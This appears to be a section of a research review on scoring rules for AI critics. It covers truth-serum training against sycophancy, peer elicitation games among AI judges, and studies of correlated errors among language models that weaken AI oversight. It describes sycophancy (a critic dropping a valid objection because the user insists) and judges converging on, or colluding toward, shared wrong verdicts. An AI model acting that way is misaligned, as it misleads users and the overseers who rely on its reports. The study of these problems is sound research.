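In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues trained models directly on the truth serum's score to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit what the user seems to believe. An AI critic is sycophantic if it finds a flaw in a proof but drops the objection because the author insists the proof is right.

One experiment used 1,000 true/false questions that were drafted with ChatGPT and then checked, with a user's opinion added to each. For example, "Is the capital of Myanmar Naypyidaw?" came with the remark "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital." For each training question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". These responses served as the truth serum's population.

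The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the responses to one question and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Truth-serum scores add up to zero when the prediction score has a weight of 1, so the group's average is zero and training makes responses with positive scores more likely.

The main test used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and 100 questions held back from training. The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points, or two questions.

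#### Why giving in should cost more

Each response is a sample from the model's distribution of answers to the question. Mytsyk and colleagues treat that distribution as the hidden fact that the truth serum recovers, so the responses correspond to critics that have each seen one piece of evidence about it. They automatically share a prior because they come from the same model. However, the score recovers only the model's distribution, which may favor a wrong answer. The training can therefore help a critic that detected a flaw without reporting it, but not one that missed the flaw.

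Their first theorem shows that, with a weight of 1, a response earns the most by giving the forecast it believes, whatever its answer and the group size. If some responses give in to the user, the best forecast accounts for them.

The second theorem shows that, in a large group with forecasts of this kind, giving in to the user scores lower on average than answering honestly, whether the other responses are all honest or some also give in. In the running example, suppose that an author insists a claim is sound and half the critics say "sound" whatever they saw. Critics allow for this in their forecasts, so those that saw a flaw forecast 20% "flawed" instead of 40%, and the rest forecast 7.5% instead of 15%. A critic that saw a flaw then expects an information score of +0.277 for objecting and −0.098 for giving in.

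The result depends on the forecasts. If the critics still forecast 40% and 15%, as though everybody were honest, objections are rarer than forecast and "sound" is more common. The same critic now expects −0.416 for objecting and +0.067 for giving in. Training should therefore make sycophancy worse until the forecasts match how critics actually answer. Sycophancy did rise early in four of the five runs that used some part of the truth-serum score, but not in a run trained on correct answers. Each kind of run was done only once, so the pattern could be noise.

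The third theorem covers a group that adopts a joint rule for turning beliefs into answers. No such rule can earn a higher information score than honesty, and any rule that gives the same answer for two different beliefs earns a lower one. Always answering the opposite of one's belief earns exactly the same score as honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model will not drift toward always reversing its answers, because it starts near honesty and every mixture of honesty and reversal earns a lower score than either alone.

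#### What the theorems leave open

Ranking behaviours by reward does not prove that training will reach the highest-ranked one, and Mytsyk and colleagues say they have not proved this. Their theorems compare average scores while everyone's behaviour stays fixed, whereas GRPO changes the behaviour of all 64 responses at once. Most of the theorems also hold only for very large groups.

The clearest danger is that the model's responses become unanimous. When all the responses agree and forecast that agreement, they all score zero, so training has no differences to learn from and the model stays unanimous. Training can even reward the move toward unanimity, because the shared answer still counts as surprisingly common while the forecasts underestimate the agreement.

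Honest answering can also earn more on average but less on individual questions. Suppose a response's own answer is little help in predicting the others, so every forecast is close to 50%. If 90% of the model's honest answers already agree with the user, always siding with the user earns 0.59 and honest answering earns 0.37. If only 10% agree, siding with the user earns −1.61. Honest answering earns more across the two questions, but training on the first alone would teach the model to agree with the user. Mytsyk and colleagues consider this the least harmful place for the incentive to fail, since the model's honest answers mostly match the user's view anyway.

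### What each part of the score did

To find out which part of the score mattered, Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3-3B with different weights on the information and prediction scores. They also trained it with a plain reward for correct answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points when the model answered without having to make a forecast.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
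|---|---|---|
| **Both scores, equal weight** | −19 | +13 |
| **Prediction score doubled** | −21 | +16 |
| **Information score doubled** | −14 | +12 |
| **Prediction score only** | −14 | +11 |
| **Information score only** | +24 | −29 |
| **Correct answers** | −18 | +17 |

With the information score alone, the model collapsed onto a single answer. That score doesn't reward accurate forecasts, so the standard for what counts as surprising can drift away from the group's actual answers. Under the prompt that asks for a forecast, the collapsed model appeared to succeed because it never changed its answer to suit the user. The only sign of the problem was its accuracy of about 50% on a balanced set of questions, which an editor without verified answers could not measure.

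Rewarding the prediction score alone achieved most of the improvement, which is harder to explain, because that score does not depend on the response's answer and so in theory gives the model no reason to stop agreeing with the user. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested guesses. The prompt tells the model that it will earn rewards for answers more common than expected, which may itself discourage agreement with the user. Responses that give the majority answer may also tend to make better predictions, so rewarding the predictions would indirectly reward the answers. In either case, the improvement is weaker evidence for the truth serum's logic than it appears from the headline figures.

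Mytsyk and colleagues also did not compare their method with a plain majority vote. Earlier researchers have trained models to reason better by rewarding the answer that most of the model's own samples reach, but Mytsyk and colleagues know of no attempt to use this against sycophancy. SmolLM3-3B kept its answer on 77% of questions before training, so most of its samples may usually have been honest, and rewarding the majority answer might have worked nearly as well.

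#### Other models and a longer test

The effects of the same reward varied across five open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The first two columns of numbers show the change, in percentage points, in how often the user's opinion changed the answer. The last column shows the change in how many of five turns a model held its position in a separate test where the user kept pushing back.

| Model | Without a forecast | With a forecast | Turns before giving in |
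|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM3-3B** | −19 | −19 | +0.79 |
| **Phi-3-mini** | −9 | −12 | +1.04 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | +1 | −9 | +0.28 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | +2 | −3 | +0.18 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | +3 | −1 | +0.62 |

On the true/false questions, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 improved by a statistically significant amount, and Phi-3 did so only when it had to forecast. Phi-3 also collapsed onto one answer late in training. The automatic rule for choosing a version picked the collapsed one, so the researchers used the correct answers to select an earlier version by hand. Qwen3 changed its answer only 10% of the time to begin with, which left less room to improve. Some of the gains in the forecasting column come from Qwen3 and Phi-3 learning to format their answers so that the software could read them.

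Results look better on the longer test, with significant gains for SmolLM3, Phi-3 and Gemma, but a model that always gave the same answer would have scored well on two of its three parts. In the third part, the model chooses between a false assumption and its correction, listed in random order. A model that always gave the same answer would last about 2.5 turns on average in this part, compared with 2.96 for Phi-3.

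Mytsyk and colleagues trained each configuration with one random seed. They ran 166 significance tests, and 77 of the results remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

#### Against methods that use correct answers

They also compared the truth serum with three existing methods, all of which learn from correct answers. The strongest fine-tunes a model on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. It cut changed answers to 1%, compared with 4% for the truth serum. A method that adjusts only the parts of the model responsible for sycophancy cut them to 3%, but it lost 15 points of accuracy when the prompt was changed to ask for a forecast. The third, a reinforcement-learning method called SMART, cut them only to 17%.

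The truth serum used about 80 times as much computation as either of the first two methods because the model had to write 64 responses per question. The extra computation makes sense only where correct answers are scarce. An editor with 800 verified claims of the right kind would do better to train a model on them directly.

### A weaker guarantee and a better result

Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the truth serum with other payment rules, with a surprising result. In theory, Robust BTS suits 64 responses better than the original truth serum, which needs a very large crowd. They tested Robust BTS in its plain form and in a randomised form that pays every group the same total. They also tested the Peer Truth Serum, keeping a separate tally for each question and updating it with the model's own earlier answers. The changes, again without a forecast, are in percentage points.

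| Rule | When honesty is an equilibrium | Pays more for rarer answers | Changed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian truth serum** | Very large groups | Yes | −19 | +13 |
| **Peer Truth Serum** | If beliefs suit the tally | Yes | −15 | +14 |
| **Robust BTS, randomised** | Three or more | No | 0 | −5 |
| **Robust BTS, plain** | Three or more | No | +11 | −13 |

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the premium for rare answers made the difference. GRPO uses only reward differences within a group, so a group's total reward does not matter, and a guarantee that honesty is the highest-reward equilibrium is much less useful. Honest responses must instead outscore the others in groups where some responses have given in to the user's view. A premium for rare answers creates this difference in scores. Robust BTS rewards a response for matching a peer whatever answer they share,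 so it does not penalize a group for drifting towards the user's view.

They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation. Robust BTS compares each response with two others, while the truth serum compares it with the whole group, so Robust BTS scores are much noisier and may have been too noisy to learn from. Testing four rules on one set of questions cannot distinguish the two explanations, but averaging each response's Robust BTS score over many pairs of peers and training again could.

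### Choosing the surprisingly likely answer

Surprise had already helped language models without any training. Goel (2023), in *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, took the idea from the Peer Truth Serum. When a model has several candidate answers to choose from, the usual method picks the one it finds most probable. Goel instead divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark:

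τ(answer, question) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?").

The paper's example is a question about which Dutch city houses the government. "Amsterdam" is a likely guess for almost any question about Dutch cities. Suppose a model assigns 40% to "Amsterdam" and 30% to "The Hague" after the question, but after a bare question mark it assigns "Amsterdam" ten times the probability of "The Hague". "The Hague" then scores 7.5 times as high as "Amsterdam".

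Goel tested this with untuned versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions and come with candidate answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method picked a correct answer.

| Model | Most probable | Most probable, adjusted for length | Surprisingly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | 36 | 36 | 52 |
| **LLaMA-2 7B** | 34 | 54 | 58 |
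| **LLaMA-2 13B** | 43 | 55 | 59 |
| **LLaMA-2 70B** | 37 | 51 | 58 |

Choosing answers by surprise gains up to 24 points over the usual method. For the LLaMA-2 models, however, simply adjusting for answer length, without measuring surprise, achieves most of that gain, and surprise adds another four to seven points. With the smaller LLaMA-2 model, choosing by surprise corrected 313 answers that the usual method got wrong, but got 120 wrong that the usual method got right.

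The same model got much worse on some kinds of question. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation, and from 86% to 29% on logical truisms such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" In many of the categories that got worse, the benchmark's correct answer is "I have no comment", which could follow almost any question and so is never surprising. An editor would probably have similar trouble with "I found no flaw". That is the correct report on most sound claims, but it is also the least distinctive thing a critic can write, so a rule that favours surprising text would tend to favour an invented objection. Goel suggests accepting a surprising answer only if its probability after the question is high enough, but someone would have to tune that threshold.

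Two further tests showed that the method rarely lowers scores on ordinary questions. Scores rose by five to nine points on choosing the ending of a story, and changed by −1 to +4 points on choosing the cause or effect of an event.

Goel left open how to make a model write surprisingly likely answers instead of picking them from a list, and named reinforcement learning as one possibility. Mytsyk and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this almost three years later. They cite a warning by Denisov-Blanch and co-authors (2026) that combining language models' answers by polling doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the answers share. They take this as a reason to reward surprise rather than agreement. But the truth serum can also reward a shared misconception, as it did in the example where 30% of respondents ran the same model.

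### Judges that adjust to one another

In the Peer Elicitation Games of Chen and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-7B answers multiple-choice questions, and three different models of about the same size judge whether each answer is correct. Each judge earns the determinant payment with each of the other two, computed over batches of eight questions.

The judges then revise their verdicts over ten rounds. Each judge starts with a probability of saying "correct" for every answer. After each round, the procedure multiplies the probability of each verdict by an exponential factor that grows with how much that verdict would raise the judge's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if the factor is 1.22 for "correct" and 1 for "incorrect", a judge at 50% "correct" moves to 55%. The majority verdict then serves as the signal for correcting the model that answers the questions.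 Once the initial probabilities are available, the revisions take under 20 seconds per benchmark, whereas Mytsyk and colleagues needed full training runs.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ARC (school science questions, split into an easy and a hard set), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The "other methods" include ranking answers by probability and a game that rewards the answering model and a single judge for agreeing.

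| Benchmark | Best of the other methods | Best judge alone | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Easy** | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| **ARC-Challenge** | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| **MMLU** | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| **GPQA** | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise gains of about ten points over the other methods on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Against the best single judge, the gains are four and eight points. On GPQA, every method in the table scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the improvement there means little. The paper also compares the judges with much larger models, such as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but those models date from 2023 or earlier.

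On ARC-Challenge, the three judges started at 57%, 60% and 83%, and all finished between 85% and 86%. We would expect this convergence if the payments pull each judge's verdict on a question towards its peers' verdicts on that question. The proof that the determinant rule rewards honesty assumes that a judge applies one strategy to every claim, so it doesn't cover a judge that revises its verdicts claim by claim. The procedure may work more like a vote in which confident judges count for more, which can be very useful without revealing what any judge privately concluded.

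It can also fail, as a majority vote can, when most judges make the same mistake. One sample question asks for an example of learned behaviour, and the answering model chose a mouse running from a coyote, which is instinct. All three judges accepted this answer at first, and two still did after the revisions, so the majority verdict stayed wrong.

#### The convergence claims

Chen and colleagues prove that each judge's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. This no-regret guarantee doesn't rule out collusion, as Feng and colleagues showed. Chen and colleagues also prove that the judges' strategies converge to a unique equilibrium in which all of them are honest.

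The equilibrium can be unique only because the theory assumes the judges stay close to an honest starting point. Without that restriction, relabelling and uninformative reporting would also be equilibria. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for judges that training has made deceptive.

The proofs also assume that a judge's expected reward is a concave function of its strategy near honesty. Under the determinant rule, the expected reward is convex for a judge that uses one strategy throughout. A critic that never objects gets nothing, so if the reward were concave, a critic that withholds half its objections would get at least half of an honest critic's reward, but it gets only a quarter. The conclusion may still hold, because a critic close to honesty gets a higher reward as it moves closer, but it would need a different proof.

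Larger batches of questions should make the determinant payments less noisy. But when Chen and colleagues increased the batch from 4 to 15 questions, accuracy stayed steady on ARC-Easy and fell slightly on the other benchmarks. They suggest that larger batches contain more varied questions, which breaks the assumption that all the questions are similar.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges err independently, reasoning that each judge runs separately. But two of the three judges come from the Qwen family, and one of them also generated the answers.

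## Measurements of how often language models make the same mistake

A high peer score is evidence of accuracy only if critics' errors are independent given the correct answer, as Chen and colleagues assume of their judges. Since early 2025, researchers have tested this assumption by giving many models questions with known answers and comparing their wrong answers. The models share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, but the size of the excess depends on how many shared mistakes one expects from independent errors.

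### What chance alone would produce

Two models can go wrong on the same questions, and when they do, they can also give the same wrong answer. Each kind of overlap needs a baseline, because accurate models coincide often just by both being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) start from a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

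"Observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is that share for two independent models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A result of 0 means no more overlap than the accuracies imply, and 1 means complete overlap.

The running example shows how error consistency can mislead. Each critic gives the right verdict on 84% of claims, so the expected share is 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.73. The observed share is 0.76, which makes error consistency 0.11, even though the example assumes that the critics err independently on each claim. The excess arises because both critics err more often on flawed claims, missing 40% of flaws but wrongly objecting to only 10% of sound claims. Computing the expected share separately for flawed and sound claims removes it. Real questions vary in difficulty much more than this, and a researcher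 has to estimate each one's difficulty from how often models get it right.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. But it estimates chance agreement from the models' overall accuracy, so it does not adjust for the difficulty of each question.

### The same wrong options

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

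When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors. Every pair of models exceeded the random rate on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs did on Helm.

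Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who have never met will often choose the same one. Part of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions and would appear with any test-takers. Editors still face the problem, because a plausible but flawed proof tempts its critics to make the same mistake.

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by only 2. Also on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the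 two models. An editor who used both as critics might not have gotten two independent judgments.

### Does the overlap grow with capability?

Kim and colleagues find that more accurate models share more of their errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Their regression estimates that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. The increase on the Hugging Face questions is smaller, from about 40% to 45%. Goel and colleagues report the same trend using a different measure, CAPA, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on how shared errors are measured.

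Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. If 3 questions in 100 have a wrong key and both models answer them correctly, those questions make up 3 of each model's 30 apparent errors when the models score 70%, and 3 of 10 when they score 90%. Measured agreement on errors would then rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were no more alike.

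Faulty answer keys are common enough to affect these measurements. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave two models 100 trivia questions and checked by hand the 26 answers that software had marked wrong. Seven were right, and two more concerned a question whose answer is disputed. Both studies of the trend rely on benchmark keys and tested models from early 2025 or before. The evidence that overlap grows with capability is consistent, but the size of the overlap among current models is therefore uncertain.

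### What a majority vote gains

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer group of fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

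Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group has the knowledge to answer the questions, but that no unsupervised rule for combining the models' answers can recover it. The figures support a weaker conclusion. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, so the 98.4% is no evidence that the group has any knowledge. The 87% has no baseline either. If it is the average share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and a question that two models missed at random averages 67%. The researchers also did not ask models to forecast one another's answers, so they could not test the surprisingly popular rule, which is unsupervised.

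The majority vote is better evidence of shared errors. The fifteen models averaged 74.5% accuracy, and if their errors were independent, a majority would choose the right answer on about 98% of questions. The actual vote fell 14 points short of that. It still beat eleven of the fifteen models, so it is useful to an editor who doesn't know which model is best.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest items asked about a document that the models did not have, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Similarly, an editor's critics who read a claim without its supplementary data could all reach the same wrong verdict without sharing a misconception.

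Voting also fails to help when the votes come from repeated attempts. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested ways of polling models for truthful answers on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain over a single answer, even at 25 times the cost. They argue that extra attempts help in mathematics and code because something outside the model can filter out the wrong ones, whereas polling has no such filter and can only return what the models already tend to say. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, probably a conference version of the same study, adds forecasting tasks and attributes the failure to shared mistakes.

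A rule trained on verified answers may do better. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small network to choose among the answers of three open models, using features such as how similar the answers were and which model wrote each. The network beat the best single model by 4.6 points and the majority vote by 8.1, so the vote again did worse than the best model. The result needs checking, because the paper describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. Training also required 800 verified answers for each benchmark, and an editor with that many verified claims could use other methods.

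### The case for trusting agreement

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. A panel of four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work. Liu then used the panel's answers to pick one of twelve solutions that Qwen had written.

On 674 olympiad problems, the panel picked a correct solution 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the most common answer among Qwen's own twelve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the figures were 56.7% and 36.7%. Qwen did worse than both methods when it graded its own solutions. Agreement also predicted whether code was correct. Programs that behaved identically across the whole panel passed held-out tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the panel split. Liu also used the panel's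 consensus to choose training examples, and small models trained on them gained most of the improvement they would have got from verified answers.

Liu attributes the gains to models agreeing more often on right answers than on wrong ones. A contest problem has one correct number and many incorrect ones, so four models that make different mistakes will disagree. The gains were small where this does not hold. On GPQA, a graduate science benchmark, the panel beat Qwen's own majority by 2.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from many subjects, it won by 2.4 points. Most of Liu's large gains come from mathematics, so Liu's results conflict less with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest.

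#### The shared-error floor

Sometimes the whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate at which this happens the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. The table lists this rate for each benchmark, in percent.

| Benchmark | Panel's most common answer is correct | Panel is unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K (school mathematics)** | 97.3 | 1.4 |
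| **MATH-500** | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| **OlympiadBench** | 73.4 | 4.0 |
| **AIME 2024** | 70.0 | 0 |
| **AIME 2025** | 43.3 | 0 |
| **GPQA** | 36.9 | 3.0 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 45.8 | 14.3 |

Liu describes the floor as near zero on mathematics and higher on science, but the floor is higher on the olympiad problems than on GPQA. Each of the two zeros comes from a set of 30 problems.

The floor understates the risk to an editor who trusts unanimous panels, because it is a share of all questions rather than of the unanimous ones. A unanimous answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro figures imply that the panel was unanimous on about 480 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 143 of those.

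Liu predicts the floor from three measured quantities: the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that a wrong model lands on the most popular wrong answer. Each problem has its own difficulty, drawn at random so that errors have the correlation ρ. For a panel of M models,

floor = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where p is the chance that a model solves the problem and E is the average over problems. The second factor is the chance that every model fails, and sᴹ is the chance that they all then land on the same wrong answer. With difficulty spread in the way Liu assumes, the second factor is a product of M terms, ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j) for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

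The simple version predicted 41% on MMLU-Pro, where the true figure was 14%. A refined version that allows for several popular wrong answers differed from the observed floor by less than one percentage point on average. Liu measures a, ρ and s on questions with known answers, and estimates that a few hundred such questions are enough.

#### Conventions behind the unanimous errors

Liu inspected all six GPQA questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong. On two, the panel was right and the grading software did not recognise its wording. On each of the other four, all four models followed the same habit. On one, they gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram, which is arguably correct too. On another, they linked an absorption line to its most familiar source in astronomy. On a third, they used the same modelling assumption for a particle accelerator and got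 2,500 revolutions, while the key has 3,536. On the last, a chemistry problem, they left out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

Referees and authors share habits of this kind. If a paper relies on a standard assumption that does not hold in its case, critics that make the assumption automatically may all pass the paper.

#### How different are different developers' models?

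Liu attributes the panel's advantage to less correlated errors. The table compares error correlation for repeated samples of one model, three Qwen models of different sizes, and models from different developers.

| Benchmark | One model, resampled | One family | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| **MATH-500** | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| **GPQA** | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
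| **AIME 2024** | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| **AIME 2025** | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **Mean** | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Replacing a resampled model with distinct models clearly helps. Choosing them from different developers helps on average, but on three of the five benchmarks, errors were more correlated between models from different developers than within the Qwen family. Most of the difference in the means comes from the 30 AIME 2024 problems. When Liu compared distinct models with resampled ones of equal accuracy, the distinct models gained 12 to 17 points on those problems and between −1 and 4 points on GPQA and AIME 2025.

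### Many samples from one model

Repeated responses from one model, like those Mytsyk and colleagues used as a crowd, often agree on a wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask how much of that agreement independent sampling alone cannot explain.

Zhang and colleagues used data from Ding's (2026) *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit of agreement as a sign of confidence. In these data, versions of GPT-4.1 answered GPQA and AIME questions 50 times per run. Zhang and colleagues took the runs whose most common answer was wrong and measured the share of the 50 answers that matched it. They then simulated 50 independent answers to the same questions under several baselines.

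Matching the difficulty of each question turned out to be essential. A simulation that gave every GPQA question the model's average accuracy produced a wrong consensus in at most 0.6% of runs in three of the four test conditions, and 8.8% in the fourth. The real rate was 42% to 60%. The simulation's rates were too low because a model's chance of being right varies so much between questions. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, but the majority of fifty samples will be wrong on nearly all of the harder questions.

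The table shows how much of the observed agreement each difficulty-matched baseline reproduced.

| What the simulation allows | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers spread evenly** | 43–55% | 34–44% |
| **Each question has its own favourite wrong answers** | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| **Favourites also vary from run to run** | 85–101% | 140–210% |

For the middle row, Zhang and colleagues avoided circularity by estimating each question's favourites from its other runs. When each question has a favourite wrong answer, independent draws produce most of the agreement on GPQA. The remaining agreement on AIME could come from variation between runs, since the last baseline, which allows for that variation, more than accounts for it. Such variation is likely because the data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts. When Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models under one fixed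 protocol, the baseline with favourites reproduced essentially all the agreement on both benchmarks.

Repeated samples from the same model behave much like independent draws from a fixed distribution over answers, and the error is in that distribution. Taking 64 samples instead of 4 gives a more precise estimate of the distribution but no new evidence about whether the claim is true.

In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, two models made 17 real errors, and all three further samples repeated six of them. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. A right answer ranked above a wrong one 94–96% of the time by confidence and 77–79% by agreement. The exact figures mean little with so few errors, but the results favour asking critics for probabilities as well as verdicts.

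### What a peer score would pay for

In the running example, suppose the two critics are still right on 84% of claims and object to one in five, but the correlation between their errors is 0.47 instead of 0.11. The higher figure is Liu's average for models from different developers. The critics now agree on 86% of claims instead of 76%. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn 18 cents a claim instead of 8, though neither has become more accurate. The extra 10 cents rewards them for making the same mistakes, and a critic cannot tell it from payment for insight.

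The floor rises more steeply. With only two verdicts, every wrong critic gives the same wrong verdict, so s is 1. In the running example, four independent critics are unanimously wrong on about 0.5% of claims, but Liu's formula gives 4.8% with a correlation of 0.47.

On 22 questions in the Colombian test, only one to three of the fifteen models gave the correct answer. On these questions, a rule that rewards matching a random peer would usually have given the wrong models higher scores than the right ones, and training on those scores would have pushed the right models towards the common error. No model in the test was deceptive, so an honest majority, which protected the score in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, would not have helped.

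Goel and colleagues also found that when a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's answers, it gains more on tasks where the two models differ more. Critics that already make the same mistakes would therefore gain less from training on one another's answers.

### From answers to objections

Nearly all these measurements come from models answering questions, whereas a critic judges someone else's work. When a verdict has only two options, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, so how often they do is uninformative. The correlation between their errors is the useful figure, but the 0.47 was measured on models solving problems. Nobody has shown that critics' errors are that strongly correlated when they judge claims.

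Written objections are probably a mixed case. A critic can invent a flaw in many places, so false objections may differ from critic to critic, as wrong answers to contest problems do. If so, agreement between two critics on a specific error would be good evidence that the error is real. But critics that miss a flaw all report the same thing. The seven planted errors that every system in Litvak's comparison missed were all omissions, which suggests a shared blind spot.

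The measurements most similar to critique come from studies of models acting as judges. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each developer mark the other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judges accepted wrong answers that matched theirs, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer. They also underrated stronger models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

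That pattern is especially worrying when a model also wrote the claim. Benchmark questions exist before anyone answers them, but a machine-written proof reaches the editor only after its author has failed to notice anything wrong. Its remaining flaws are the kind its author tends to miss, so a critic that tends to miss the same kind will overlook more of them than you would expect from its average accuracy.

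Two studies look at judgments without a clear right answer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and different models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human raters, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Jordanova (2026) had five leading models judge 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. The models gave differing verdicts on 63% of the 997 claims they all judged, and on 23% the highest and lowest verdicts were at least two steps apart. Critics of real claims evidently disagree often, but without the right answers we can't tell how often the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

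Recording which planted errors each of Zubeldia and colleagues' AI reviewers caught would directly test whether the reviewers miss the same errors more often than the difficulty of each error predicts.

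## Designs for scoring written objections, with and without occasional checks

An editor learns more from a sentence explaining which step fails than from the word "flawed". But two critics rarely use the same words, so someone must judge whether their objections match. "The standard errors are too small" and "the analysis ignores clustering" may describe the same mistake or different ones. The multi-task rules also need a fixed list of answers to estimate how often two reports agree by chance, but nobody can list every possible objection.

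Two critics can also both be right without raising any of the same objections. Litvak's ten papers contained an average of ten planted errors each, and the worst system caught about three per paper. If two such critics each found three of the ten at random, they would share fewer than one on average and none 29% of the time. A rule that rewarded only matching objections would not reward most of their correct work. It would also never reward a true objection that only one critic thought of, which may be the one the editor most needs.

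### Predicting one review from another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used the 2005 method but replaced the editor's table of probabilities with a language model. They gave the model reviewer A's review, had it predict reviewer B's, and paid A the logarithm of the probability it assigned to B's actual review. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* later applied the same idea to models' answers.

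Much of a typical review can be written without reading the paper carefully. Suppose B's review mentions that the paper proposes a new loss function, and objects that a lemma fails for odd numbers. If A has only paraphrased the abstract, A's review might raise the probability of B's remark about the loss function from 10% to 80%, which adds ln 8, or 2.1, to A's score. In Lu and colleagues' second version, the predictor is given the abstract first, so the remark already has a probability of 80% and A's paraphrase adds nothing. If A has also found the faulty lemma, and this raises the probability of B's objection from 0.1% to 5%, A gains ln 50, or 3.9, in both versions.

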